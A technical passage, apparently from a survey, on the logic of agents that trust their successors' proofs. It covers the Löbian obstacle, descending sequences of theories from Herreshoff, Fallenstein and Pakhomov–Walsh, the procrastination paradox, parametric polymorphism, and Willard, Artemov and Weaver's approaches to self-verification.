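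Rogers's belief solves the problem of the assistant that reports proofs, much as Weaver's wider licence does. It also describes a human designer's position well. If the reservoir's designers believe that T is sound, or merely consistent, they can build the first program and expect it to keep the water below the top of the dam. But a program that may act only on proofs in T cannot use their belief to build a copy of itself. If the designers also let the program act on the belief that T is sound, it could build a successor that acts only on proofs in T. To build a successor that follows the new rule, however, it would need to establish that T⁺ is sound, or at least consistent.

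## Chains of theories that keep their strength

If the first agent in a line uses R₁₀₀, the theory that adds reflection to PA a hundred times, the line reaches PA after a hundred generations and stops. An endless line needs an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each of which proves that the next is trustworthy. The theories may lose theorems at every step, as long as they never fall below some fixed strength.

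### Trust without a condition

The obvious attempt is to let S₀ be PA plus the reflection principle for S₁, let S₁ be PA plus the reflection principle for S₂, and so on forever. This definition is legitimate even though it never reaches a starting point, because the technique that lets a sentence refer to its own code also yields a single formula that describes the axioms of Sₙ for every n.

All these theories are inconsistent. Let I be the sentence "for every n, Sₙ is inconsistent", and suppose PA proves I. Each Sₙ contains PA, so it proves that Sₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. But Sₙ also proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, because one of its reflection axioms is "if Sₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Each Sₙ is therefore inconsistent, so I holds. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if PA proves I, then I". By Löb's theorem, PA proves I, and since PA is sound, I is true.

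This argument uses only one fact about the sequence, that PA proves "for every n, Sₙ proves Con(Sₙ₊₁)", so it also rules out many other sequences. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently proved the general result. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) states it for extensions of PA: no program can list a sequence of consistent theories, each with axioms that a program can list, for which PA proves that every theory proves the next one consistent. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, give a new proof that replaces PA with EA and assumes only that the first theory, T₀, is consistent.

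The theorem allows a sequence in which every theory proves the next one consistent, as long as PA cannot prove that they all do.

### Herreshoff's condition

Marcello Herreshoff found a sequence of this kind, which appears in his 2013 paper with Yudkowsky on tiling agents. Let ψ(n) be the bounded formula "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF". The theory Hₙ is PA plus the following axiom for each formula φ:

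ψ(n) → for every x, if Hₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

If ZF is consistent, ψ(7) is a true bounded sentence, so PA proves it by calculation. H₇ then proves the reflection principle for H₈ unconditionally, and every other theory in the list does the same for the next one. But the natural way to prove this for all n at once would be to prove "for every n, ψ(n)", which is Con(ZF), and PA cannot prove that. The argument that ruled out the sequence S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on therefore does not apply.

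To show that H₀ is consistent if ZF is, we first reason inside ZF and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Let N be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZF. PA refutes ψ(N), so the extra axioms of H_N are trivially true and H_N proves the same theorems as PA. For each n below N, PA proves ψ(n), so Hₙ is PA plus reflection for Hₙ₊₁. The theory before H_N is therefore R₁, the one before that is R₂, and so on back to H₀, which is R_N. ZF proves that every theory in the sequence R₁, R₂, R₃, … is sound, so H₀ is consistent.

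This shows that ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then H₀ is consistent", and therefore "if H₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". If H₀ were inconsistent, its inconsistency would be a true Σ1 sentence, so ZF would prove it and would therefore prove Con(ZF). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, H₀ is too. The later theories are then also consistent, because if Hₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Hₙ would prove both this and Con(Hₙ₊₁), and so would be inconsistent too.

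The theories get weaker along the line, since Hₙ proves Con(Hₙ₊₁) and Hₙ₊₁ does not. But every Hₙ contains every theory in the sequence R₁, R₂, R₃, …, so no agent in the line has to reason in a theory as weak as R₁₀₀. Every Hₙ contains PA, so every Hₙ proves reflection for PA and thus contains R₁. By the same reasoning, every Hₙ proves reflection for R₁ and thus contains R₂, and so on.

### A line that expects to end

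Fallenstein notes that Herreshoff's theories are consistent but unsound. We can use Löb's theorem again to show that they prove a false sentence, namely that ZF is inconsistent. Let J be the sentence "for every n, Hₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves J. Then each Hₙ proves that Hₙ₊₁ proves that ZF is inconsistent. Now reason in Hₙ. If ψ(n) holds, then Hₙ₊₁ is trustworthy, so ZF is inconsistent. If ψ(n) fails, then n codes a contradiction in ZF, so ZF is again inconsistent. Hence every Hₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent, and J is true. We can carry out this argument in PA, so PA proves J by Löb's theorem.

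An agent that reasons in H₀ therefore believes that some number N codes a contradiction in ZF. It expects agent N in its line to reason, in effect, in PA and to be unable to approve a successor that reasons in H_N₊₁. It therefore expects the line to end, although the line never ends if ZF is consistent. Waiting will not correct the mistake, because for each specific number, such as 10 or a trillion, H₀ also proves that N is greater.

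Like Anna's theory A, H₀ is consistent, so its Π1 and bounded theorems are true. If it proves that an action will never let water over the dam, the water will stay below the top. It also does not prove the false bounded statement that the line ends within a trillion generations. The statement "the line ends at some generation" is Σ1 and false, and an agent that used it in planning might postpone a repair until after the last generation.

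If ZF is consistent, an endless line of agents that use Herreshoff's theories is safe for a Π1 goal, such as keeping the water in the reservoir. The same line can fail completely at a Σ1 goal, as a simpler example shows.

### The procrastination paradox

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a hypothetical agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or wait. If it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code.

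Suppose the agent trusts any proof its later self may find. It can then reason that if it waits now, at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that waiting again still leads to someone pressing it. Either way the button gets pressed, so it is fine to wait. The same argument applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. The argument at each step relies on a later step, and nothing in it guarantees a step at which the agent stops waiting.

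Fallenstein and Soares also give a formal version, in which the agent presses the button by default and takes another action only if it has a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as that of pressing. Pressing has utility 1, and waiting has the utility of whatever the agent does at the next step. If the agent's theory could prove that its own proofs of such comparisons are correct, it would prove that waiting also has utility 1.

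A theory with that much trust in itself is inconsistent by Löb's theorem, so it would justify any action. If ZFC is consistent, an agent that reasons in it cannot complete the argument for waiting, so it falls back on its default and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and they warn that a remedy for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

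Herreshoff's sequence brings back the procrastination paradox, even though its theories are consistent. Suppose agent n reasons in Hₙ and waits only if it finds a proof in Hₙ that a later agent will press the button. Hₙ proves that agent n + 1 will either press the button or have a proof in Hₙ₊₁ that a later agent will. It also proves that any such proof is correct. So Hₙ proves that some agent after n will press the button, and if every agent searches long enough to find its proof, none presses it. Each Hₙ then proves a false Σ1 sentence. In every model of Hₙ, some agent presses the button, but that agent's number is nonstandard.

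A deadline removes the problem, as it did for filling the reservoir. If the goal is that someone presses the button by step 1,000, the agent at that step can no longer justify waiting and has to press it.

The paradox can also arise without formal proof. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes agents that consult an oracle about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. In a similar line of agents, the oracle must assign probability 1 to the claim that someone eventually presses the button, but it is still possible that every agent waits.

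### A sequence of sound theories

Fallenstein, working with Paul Christiano, kept Herreshoff's condition but asked for less trust. The theory Fₙ is PA plus the single axiom

ψ(n) → Con(Fₙ₊₁),

where ψ(n) is now about contradictions in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, PA proves each ψ(n), so each Fₙ proves that the next theory is consistent. The proof that these theories are consistent follows the one for Herreshoff's sequence. If ZFC had a contradiction, F₀ would be equivalent to PA with a consistency statement added finitely many times, and ZFC proves that all such theories are consistent.

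These theories are also sound. The only axiom of Fₙ beyond PA is true because Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, which we can establish from outside the sequence. We cannot argue this way for Hₙ. Its extra axioms are true only if Hₙ₊₁ is sound, which depends on whether Hₙ₊₂ is sound, and so on without end.

Con(Fₙ₊₁) implies that the Π1 theorems of Fₙ₊₁ are true, so an agent that reasons in Fₙ can approve a successor that reasons in Fₙ₊₁ whenever the goal is Π1. Each successor can approve the next in the same way, without end. Unlike Herreshoff's agents, these agents never come to believe that ZFC is inconsistent. They also avoid the button paradox. Fₙ does not prove that the Σ1 theorems of Fₙ₊₁ are true, so an agent cannot use a successor's future proof as a reason to wait.

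Some goals that involve infinite sums can also be written as Π1 sentences. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, with later rewards discounted so that the total is finite. To choose an action, the agent has to prove that its total reward is at least that of the default action, which means comparing two infinite sums. They replace this comparison with the statement that, for all s and t, the reward the action earns up to step s, plus the most it could earn afterwards, is at least the reward the default earns up to step t. If the rewards, the discount factors and the sum of the discount factors are computable rational numbers, a finite calculation can check each pair s and t, so the whole statement is Π1.

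The agents in this line lose very little strength. Each Fₙ contains Fₙ₊₁, because Fₙ proves Con(Fₙ₊₁) and can therefore prove the extra axiom of Fₙ₊₁, which is Π1. The inclusion is strict, because Fₙ₊₁ does not prove its own consistency. But every Fₙ proves Con(PA), Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on through all the theories C₁, C₂, C₃ of the earlier finite descent. Every agent in this line can therefore prove that it is harmless to connect the dam's gates to the computer that searches for a contradiction in PA, which an agent that reasons in PA cannot prove.

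Fallenstein also compares the theories by their proof-theoretic ordinals. These ordinals cannot increase along the sequence, since each theory contains the next, and no sequence of ordinals decreases forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectured that they all have the ordinal of PA, but had not checked this when writing the note.

Someone who is unsure about ZFC can use a weaker assumption. Fallenstein's alternative version defines ψ(n) as "n does not code a contradiction in F₀", so the condition refers to the sequence itself. PA then proves that if F₀ were inconsistent, it would be equivalent to PA with some finite number of consistency statements added. Anyone who believes that every such extension of PA is consistent can conclude that the alternative sequence is consistent too.

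Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay had already answered a question from the logician Haim Gaifman by finding computable sequences of consistent theories in which each theory proves the next one consistent. Walsh observes that all known examples use ad hoc definitions involving self-reference or similar devices. The theories that mathematicians work with for other reasons, from weak arithmetics to strong set theories, appear to be well-ordered by consistency strength, so any descent through them would eventually stop.

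### How much trust an endless line allows

Yudkowsky reports in a note that the theories in an infinite sequence cannot all be sound if each extends PA and proves the next one sound, not merely consistent. Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that all the theories in such a sequence have only nonstandard models, so each theory has an axiom that is false of the standard numbers. Yudkowsky calls this the Procrastination Theorem.

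Pakhomov and Walsh locate the limit more exactly by proving that no program can list a sequence of extensions of EA, each with axioms that a program can list, such that T₀ is Σ2-sound and each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is Σ2-sound. (They state this for Π3 sentences, which is equivalent.) Unlike the theorem about consistency, this one requires only that the sequence descends, not a proof that it does.

Pakhomov and Walsh write DS for the statement that some program lists such a sequence. They show that EA + DS proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem, and DS is false. Working in EA + DS, they remove T₀ from the sequence. The remaining theories T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on still descend, and "each theory proves the next one Σ2-sound" is a true Π2 sentence about them. A Σ2-sound theory is consistent with every true Π2 sentence, so T₀ is consistent with this one. T₀ also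 proves that T₁ is Σ2-sound. So T₀ together with the Π2 sentence is a consistent theory that implies DS, with the shortened sequence as the example. EA + DS therefore proves that EA + DS is consistent.

EA is so weak that Pakhomov and Walsh have to use what they call smooth proofs, which include a bound on the numbers needed to verify that each axiom used really is an axiom. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* states the result for extensions of a theory called BΣ1, where it also holds for ordinary proofs. PA contains BΣ1, so ordinary proofs are enough for the theories that agents have used so far.

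The proof breaks down for Σ1-soundness, because a Σ1-sound theory need only be consistent with the true Π1 sentences, and the statement that the sequence descends is Π2. In fact, Pakhomov and Walsh construct an infinite sequence of Σ1-sound theories in which each proves that the next is Σ1-sound. Let IΣ2 be the part of PA with induction only for Σ2 formulas. The theory Eₙ is EA plus a sentence with two parts:

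- some number p codes a proof in IΣ2 of a false Σ1 sentence
- starting from EA, one can add the Σ1-soundness of the theory reached so far p − n times, and the result is still Σ1-sound

IΣ2 is sound, so no such p exists and the sentence is false. But EA can rule out standard values of p only one at a time. For a particular value, EA checks whether it codes a proof of a Σ1 sentence in IΣ2. If it does, that Σ1 sentence is true, so EA proves it too. Eₙ therefore proves that p is greater than n, and so that p − n is at least 1. Eₙ can then remove one of the p − n additions and conclude that Eₙ₊₁, which needs only p − (n + 1) of them, is Σ1-sound.

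Pakhomov and Walsh use a version of the second incompleteness theorem to show that the theories are Σ1-sound despite their false axiom. This version implies that adding "IΣ2 is not Σ1-sound" to IΣ2 gives a Σ1-sound theory, which proves the axiom of every Eₙ. The false statement that IΣ2 proves a false Σ1 sentence is Σ2, so it will not mislead an agent that relies only on Σ1 and Π2 theorems.

A sequence of agents that use these theories passes the test of the button. Suppose that agent n waits only if it finds a proof in Eₙ, within its search limit, that a later agent will press the button. If nobody ever pressed it, agent 0 would have waited because E₀ proved a false Σ1 sentence, but E₀ proves no false Σ1 sentences. Some agent must therefore fail to find a proof within its limit and press the button. This is possible because the proof that Eₙ₊₁ is Σ1-sound involves ruling out every p up to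 n, so it gets longer as n grows.

If the agents' trust extends to sentences about sets of numbers, every line is finite. ACA₀ is a theory of numbers and sets of numbers, and a Π¹₁ sentence has the form "for every set X of numbers, φ(X)", where φ quantifies only over numbers. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that there is no infinite sequence of Π¹₁-sound extensions of ACA₀ in which each proves that the next is Π¹₁-sound. This holds even for sequences that no program can list. For trust limited to sentences about numbers, the corresponding question is partly open. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* asks whether a program that may correct each of its answers finitely many times could list a descending sequence of Σ2-sound theories.

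### Trust for κ steps

All the sequences so far give each generation a different theory. Fallenstein also found a way for every generation to use the same one, which the 2013 paper calls parametric polymorphism. The idea is to add to PA a constant κ that stands for some natural number without saying which. Call the resulting theory K. Besides the axioms of PA, with induction for formulas that contain κ, it has for each formula φ the axiom

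if κ > 0, then for every x, if K proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, κ − 1).

So K trusts its own theorems, but only after lowering κ by one.

We can show by induction that every theorem of K is true whatever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition "κ > 0" fails. Now suppose that all theorems of K are true when κ is n, and let κ be n + 1. The new axioms then state that if K proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, n) holds. This is true by assumption, so all the axioms, and hence all the theorems, are true when κ is n + 1. The argument uses a notion of truth for all formulas at once, so it can be carried out in set theory but not in PA.

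An agent that reasons in K has to state its goal in terms of κ. The reservoir program may perform an action only if K proves that the action keeps the dam safe for κ steps. Suppose the program is considering whether to build a successor with the same theory and rule. The successor will act at the next step only if K proves that the dam will then be safe for κ steps. If κ is greater than 0, the parent can conclude that the dam will be safe for κ − 1 steps from then on. Checking the present step directly gives the parent the remaining step it needs. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The parent can therefore approve the successor, which can approve another with the same theory in the same way, and so on.

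An action that causes a flood at step 5 will not pass this test. For it to pass, K would have to prove that the dam is safe for κ steps, which is false when κ is 5 or more, and K proves only statements that are true for every value of κ.

An outside observer who knows the inductive argument can conclude that the dam is safe forever, because the agent's theorem "the dam is safe for κ steps" holds for every value of κ. The agent can't draw this conclusion, because it would have to infer from "K proves φ(κ)" that φ holds of every number, including κ itself. By Löb's theorem, K can prove this implication only if it already proves φ(κ), and K doesn't even prove that κ is greater than 0.

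This solution also limits K's mathematical strength. Because κ may be 0, in which case the new axioms add nothing, K and PA prove exactly the same sentences that do not contain κ. In particular, K does not prove Con(PA), but it does prove "if κ > 0, then PA is consistent", since a contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in K. That is enough for the agent to show that a computer searching for a contradiction in PA will not flood the dam within κ steps.

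The agent could prove more theorems by assuming that κ is large, but each successor would then have to be weaker than the last, as before. K with the added axiom κ = n proves the same arithmetical sentences as the version of Rₙ that uses uniform reflection. An agent that assumes κ > 100 can therefore prove everything that R₁₀₁ proves. But the bound drops by one when the agent trusts a successor, so it can approve a successor that assumes κ > 99 but not one that assumes κ > 100. K stays the same from one generation to the next only because no agent assumes anything about the value of κ.

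The following table compares these constructions, assuming ZF is consistent. (Gödel showed, using constructible sets, that ZFC is then consistent too.) The last column lists the goals that a line of agents can safely pursue when each agent relies on what its theory proves about the next one.

| Theories | What each proves about the next | Consistent | Σ1-sound | Sound | Goals the line can serve |
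|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁₀₀, R₉₉, …, R₁, PA | It is sound | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any arithmetical goal, but only for 100 successors |
| Sₙ, unconditional trust | It is sound | No | No | No | None |
| Hₙ, Herreshoff | It is sound | Yes | No | No | Π1 |
| Fₙ, Fallenstein | It is consistent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Π1 |
| Eₙ, Pakhomov and Walsh | It is Σ1-sound | Yes | Yes | No | Π1, Σ1 and Π2 |
| K, parametric polymorphism | Its theorems hold with κ − 1 for κ, if κ > 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for every value of κ | Safety for κ steps |

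## Theories that establish a form of their own consistency

If an agent's theory T could prove Con(T), the agent could accept every Π1 sentence that T proves, including those that a successor proves in T. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory that includes EA can prove its own consistency. But logicians have found weaker theories that do, and have proposed other ways for a theory to establish its consistency. To be useful here, these theories and methods must let a reasoner infer π from "T proves π" when π is a Π1 sentence. Anna's theory A is a good test case because it is consistent but proves its own inconsistency.

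### Willard's theories

An axiom can refer to itself and state that the theory containing it is consistent. If the theory includes EA, such an axiom makes it inconsistent, as the sentence κ did. Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, describes weaker theories that remain consistent when they include such an axiom. He calls a theory self-justifying if it is consistent and proves its own consistency.

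Willard weakens arithmetic by dropping totality axioms, which state that an operation always has a result. His language replaces addition and multiplication with functions whose value never exceeds their largest input, such as subtraction, division rounded down, and maximum. One can still express 2 + 3 = 5 as 5 − 3 = 2, but this does not imply that any two numbers have a sum.

We can state Goldbach's conjecture in this language as "for every even x greater than two, there is a prime p ≤ x such that x − p is prime". We can also express divisibility without multiplication, since a positive number d divides a positive number x exactly when x/d rounds down to a larger number than (x − 1)/d does.

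For any theory T that extends PA, Willard defines a theory IS(T) with four groups of axioms:

- axioms that fix the value of a constant for each number
- basic laws for the functions, and the totality axiom for addition
- "if T proves π, then π", for each Π1 sentence π of the new language
- "there is no tableau proof of 0 = 1 from these axioms, including this one"

The third group is a Π1 reflection principle for T. With it, IS(T) can prove every Π1 theorem of T. The instance for 0 = 1 also lets IS(T) prove that T is consistent. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because IS(T) does not extend T. In particular, IS(T) does not prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

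If T is consistent, its Π1 theorems are true, so the third group of axioms is true. Willard proves that IS(T) is then consistent, so the last axiom is also true. All the axioms of IS(T) are therefore true of the standard numbers, even if T has false axioms. For example, IS(A) proves the Π1 theorems of A but not its false extra axiom, and it proves that A is consistent. Anna takes much the same sentences from A.

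The consistency axiom covers only tableau proofs. A tableau proof of φ starts from ¬φ and breaks it and the axioms into simpler sentences, branching wherever there are alternatives. The proof is complete when every branch contains some sentence and its negation. It cannot use modus ponens to combine two results proved separately. Every ordinary proof has a tableau counterpart, but the counterpart can be more than exponentially longer.

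### A theory that covers ordinary proofs

Willard's theory ISREF(T) also drops the totality axiom for addition, and does not even prove that every number has a successor. In return, its self-referential axioms cover ordinary proofs. The axiom for each sentence ψ is roughly that if j is not the last number and ψ has a proof that mentions no number above j, then ψ holds in the finite world whose only numbers are 0 to j. Since 0 = 1 holds in no such world, the theory proves that it has no ordinary proof of 0 = 1.

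The proof that ISREF(PA) is consistent also uses these finite worlds. When Willard's functions are applied to numbers in such a world, their values are also in it, so a true Π1 sentence remains true there. Suppose some proof from ISREF(PA) ends in a sentence that is false in the world that stops at i, where i is at least as large as every number the proof mentions. Take the smallest such i. Since the rules of inference preserve truth, some axiom in the proof must be false in this world. It must be a self-referential axiom, because the others are true Π1 sentences. But if that axiom is false, some other proof has a conclusion that fails in a world that stops before i, so i was not the smallest.

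The axiom "every number has a successor" would be false in each of these worlds, so the argument would fail if ISREF(PA) included it.

### The limits due to Pudlák and Solovay

Pavel Pudlák proved in 1985 that no consistent extension of Q proves that it has no ordinary proof of 0 = 1. In 1994 Robert Solovay extended this result to theories that prove only that every number has a successor, together with some basic facts about subtraction and division. He never published a proof, but Willard gives a version of it based on their correspondence.

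Assuming that every number has a successor is enough to cause trouble. To see why, we call a number v addable if u + v exists for every u. Then 0 is addable, and if v is addable, so is v + 1, because u + v has a successor. If v and w are addable, so is v + w, because we can add v to u and then add w to the result. Addition is therefore total among the addable numbers, even if the theory doesn't prove that every number is addable.

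A similar definition picks out a subcollection of the addable numbers on which multiplication is total. One more such step gives a collection J large enough for the usual coding of proofs. The derivability conditions then hold for "some number in J codes a proof of φ". By Gödel's argument, the theory can't prove that no number in J codes a proof of 0 = 1, so it also can't prove that no number at all codes one.

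A theory can include a little more arithmetic if the consistency it proves is for tableau proofs. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, reports that some theories with total addition prove their own tableau consistency, but natural theories with total multiplication do not. The result about multiplication strengthens earlier work by Zofia Adamowicz and Paweł Zbierski.

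Philosophers disagree about what these limits mean for a theory as weak as Q. Amirali Bezboruah and John Shepherdson, who showed in 1976 that Q does not prove Con(Q), agreed with Kreisel that in Q this sentence expresses only an algebraic property. Pudlák replied that Q can define a collection like J in which a stronger theory holds, and that in the stronger theory the sentence does express consistency. Franks rejects this reply because translating a stronger theory into Q does not give Q's sentences the meaning they have in that theory. He also points out that "no ordinary proof ends in a contradiction" and "no cut-free proof does" are not equivalent in a theory too weak to convert one kind of proof into the other. (Tableau proofs are cut-free.)

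### From consistency to Π1 truth without Q

A consistent theory's Π1 theorems are true if the theory proves every true bounded sentence. The theory need not contain Q, as the example of R shows. Willard's theories prove every true bounded sentence of their own language. Anna believes that PA, and hence IS(PA), is consistent, so she can accept Goldbach's conjecture if IS(PA) proves it. The axiom stating IS(PA)'s own consistency gives her no further reason to accept the conjecture, since an inconsistent theory could have such an axiom too.

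An agent that reasons in IS(PA) cannot use the argument in the same way. Suppose it learns that IS(PA) proves "for every x, δ(x)". To rule out a counterexample n, it would have to show that the counterexample leads to a contradiction. The proof that δ(n) is false may have a code much larger than n, and without total multiplication the agent can't prove that such a large number exists. Even if it could, the contradiction would come from joining two proofs, and the consistency axiom rules out only tableau proofs of a contradiction.

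So in these theories, consistency no longer implies Π1 reflection. Willard proves that no consistent theory that proves PA's Π1 theorems in his language can prove its own Π1 reflection principle, even if it has no totality axioms. Let T be such a theory, and let θ be a Π1 sentence that is equivalent in T to "T does not prove θ". If T proved "if T proves θ, then θ", it would prove θ, because θ also follows from "T does not prove θ". Some number would then code this proof of θ. T could verify this by calculation, so it would also prove ¬θ and be inconsistent.

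As a substitute, ISREF(PA) proves what Willard calls a tangibility reflection principle. If the theory proves "for every x, δ(x)", the principle implies that δ(x) holds for every x with at least two numbers above it. Every number has two numbers above it, but the theory can't prove this, so the principle allows for exceptions among the last two numbers, in case the numbers end.

For example, an agent that reasons in ISREF(PA) and learns that the theory proves the dam is safe on every day can conclude that it is safe on day 1,000, or on any other stated day, but not that it is safe on every day, because the agent can't rule out that there is a last day.

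Willard acknowledges that theories without multiplication are awkward to use. He studied them partly because people seem to rely on their own consistency when they think, and he wanted to know how much of that reliance a formal theory could reproduce. He describes the self-referential axiom as a kind of instinctive faith that falls short of a proof.

### Consistency for proofs up to a stated length

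Let C(n) now be the sentence "n does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1". PA proves C(n) for each n, but it does not prove the single sentence that C(n) holds for every n. For each n, it also proves the bounded consistency statement that no PA proof of at most n characters ends in 0 = 1.

A proof of this statement that checked every string of up to n characters would grow exponentially with n. Pudlák showed in the 1980s that there are proofs whose length grows only polynomially. PA cannot define truth for all arithmetical sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, and the shorter proofs use these definitions. A proof of at most n characters contains only formulas of at most n characters. PA can define truth for these formulas, show that the axioms among them are true and that the rules preserve truth, and conclude that no such proof ends in 0 = 1.

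The same argument shows that any sentence with a PA proof of at most n characters is true. So if Anna learns that Goldbach's conjecture has a PA proof of at most a million characters, she can derive the conjecture in PA. To raise the limit to two million characters, she would need a new argument with a more complex definition of truth.

### Artemov's selector proofs

Artemov (2026), in *Two Models of Consistency*, argues that PA does prove its own consistency, and that Con(PA) is the wrong way to formalize it. The quantifier in Con(PA) ranges over every object in a model of PA, including any nonstandard numbers, but an actual proof always has a standard code. Artemov therefore identifies the consistency of PA with the infinite list C(0), C(1), C(2), …, where C(n) is the sentence that n does not code a PA proof of a contradiction. On this view, the unprovability of Con(PA) shows only that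 PA cannot prove something stronger than its consistency.

Proving each sentence on the list separately is not enough for Artemov. He requires a selector proof, which has two parts:

- a selector, which is a computable operation that turns each number n into a PA proof of the nth sentence on the list
- a verifier, which is a single PA proof that the selector works for every n

Mathematicians already prove some general results this way. For example, to show that PA proves "φ if and only if not not φ" for every sentence φ, they describe how to build the proof from φ, and PA can prove that the method always works.

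Artemov's selector for consistency uses the restricted truth definitions described above. Given a derivation, it finds the complexity of the formulas, defines truth for that complexity, and proves that every line is true, so the last line is not 0 = 1. More complex derivations require induction for more complex formulas, so no finite set of PA's axioms is enough for all of them.

Artemov calls this a non-compact proof. In a compact proof, the selector's proofs would all use the same finite set of axioms, and PA could verify that they do. PA would then prove Con(PA), because it can prove that the theorems of each finite set of its axioms are true. Artemov concludes that Gödel's second theorem rules out only compact proofs of consistency. He published the selector proof in a journal in 2025 and restated the conclusion in a lecture in Bern in April 2026.

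For some theories, a selector is easy to find. One is the first infinite stage of Turing's sequence, which combines PA, PA + Con(PA) and so on. Any proof in the combined theory uses finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some finite stage. The consistency of that stage is an axiom of the combined theory, so the proof doesn't end in 0 = 1. But Artemov cites a result of Taishi Kurahashi and Sinclaire that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA) or any stronger theory.

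One objection is that selector proofs of a theory's own consistency are too easy to obtain. Feferman's argument that T proves every C(n), with C now about proofs in T, provides one, because each of its two cases gives the selector a way to build a proof of C(n). This works for A, which also proves its own inconsistency, and it would work for a theory that really was inconsistent. Such a selector proof is therefore no evidence that a theory is consistent.

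Artemov answers a similar objection by saying that he offers a particular mathematical argument, and that such an argument would fail for an inconsistent theory. He formalises it in PA only to check that it uses no assumptions beyond PA's. This is a fair reply, but the evidence for consistency then comes from the argument about truth, which relies on induction for formulas of every complexity. That argument can reassure someone who already accepts PA's axioms, but not someone who doubts them.

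A selector proof also doesn't let PA certify its own Π1 theorems. To derive Goldbach's conjecture from "PA proves Goldbach's conjecture", PA has to rule out every possible counterexample at once, which requires Con(PA), not just its separate instances. Artemov stresses that selector proofs add no theorems to PA, so Löb's theorem applies as before. He hopes they will remove a perceived barrier to self-verifying AI, but they don't help the reservoir program approve its successor, because the program would need a single proof that covers every proof the successor might find.

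### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Another approach keeps the general statement of consistency but claims something weaker about it. Weaver calls a sentence assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. He means a proof in the informal sense of a fully convincing argument, not a derivation in a particular formal theory. We write ■φ for "φ is assertible", to distinguish it from □T φ. Weaver's axioms for assertibility are:

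- ■(φ ∨ ψ) ↔ (■φ ∨ ■ψ), where ∨ means "or"
- ■(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ (■φ ∧ ■ψ)
- if ■φ(n) for some n, then ■(for some n, φ(n))
- ■(for every n, φ(n)) if and only if, for every n, ■φ(n)
- ■(φ → ψ) → (■φ → ■ψ)
- φ → ■φ

The last axiom, which Weaver calls capture, holds because anyone who has a proof of φ can recognise it as one. He leaves out the converse, ■φ → φ. Adopting it would mean assuming that every proof is sound, including proofs that use ■φ → φ itself, which would be circular.

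Weaver uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume "φ or not φ" for every φ. He does this because proofs may refer to one another in a circle, and then we can't assume that each sentence about assertibility has a definite truth value. For ordinary sentences of arithmetic he adds "φ or not φ" as an axiom, so every theorem of PA is still provable.

A version of the liar paradox shows why both restrictions matter. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is not assertible, but by capture it is also assertible. This contradiction proves ¬L, and capture then gives ■¬L. The argument stops there without a contradiction. If we also had ■L → L, we could infer from ¬L that L is not assertible, which is L itself. If we instead had "■L or not ■L", we could rule out not ■L, because it would give L and contradict ¬L. Then L and ¬L would both be assertible, and so would 0 =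 1.

Let S be a theory that extends PA. Let S■ be S with the symbol ■, these axioms, induction for formulas that contain ■, and one more axiom, "all the axioms listed so far are assertible". The new axiom is also assertible, by capture. Modus ponens preserves assertibility because ■(φ → ψ) and ■φ together imply ■ψ. S■ therefore proves, by induction on the length of proofs, that all its theorems are assertible.

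S■ can then prove that its own consistency is assertible. By Feferman's argument, it proves that, for every number n, S■ proves "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S■". Each of these sentences is therefore assertible, and by the axiom for "for every", so is Con(S■), which combines them.

S■ cannot then infer Con(S■), since it has no axiom that leads from ■φ to φ. Weaver uses A to show why an assertible sentence need not be true. If S is A, then S■ is consistent, because we can interpret ■ as applying to every sentence. But S■ proves that 0 = 1 has a proof in S■, so it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Weaver proves that if S is sound, S■ has no false arithmetical theorems and never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible.

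Weaver proposes that whenever φ permits a machine to act, ■φ ("φ is assertible") should permit it too. If the machine learns that S■ proves φ, it can then infer ■φ and act. It can also act on "φ or □φ", where □ means provability in S■, because each disjunct implies ■φ. The rule applies to general claims too, because if S■ proves that it proves every instance of a claim, it also proves that the general claim is assertible.

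The machine thus gets the practical benefit of trusting its own Π1 theorems, but its designers have to justify the rule themselves. If they believe that S is sound, Weaver's theorem justifies the rule for all arithmetical sentences. Believing only that S is consistent is not enough, because with A the rule would permit every action that any sentence permits.

A successor that acts by itself needs a further device. Weaver uses a decreasing sequence of unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂ and so on. The first agent may act if it proves that its action gives the goal with κ₁ copies of ■ ("it is assertible that") in front. The second agent needs κ₂ copies. When the first agent considers building the second, it knows that the second will act only after proving that its own action gives the goal with κ₂ copies. The first agent can infer that this conclusion is assertible, which adds one copy and gives κ₁.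 All the agents use the same theory but different rules for acting. Weaver admits that the solution is nonstandard and suspects that delegating actions has no standard solution.

### Support without derivation

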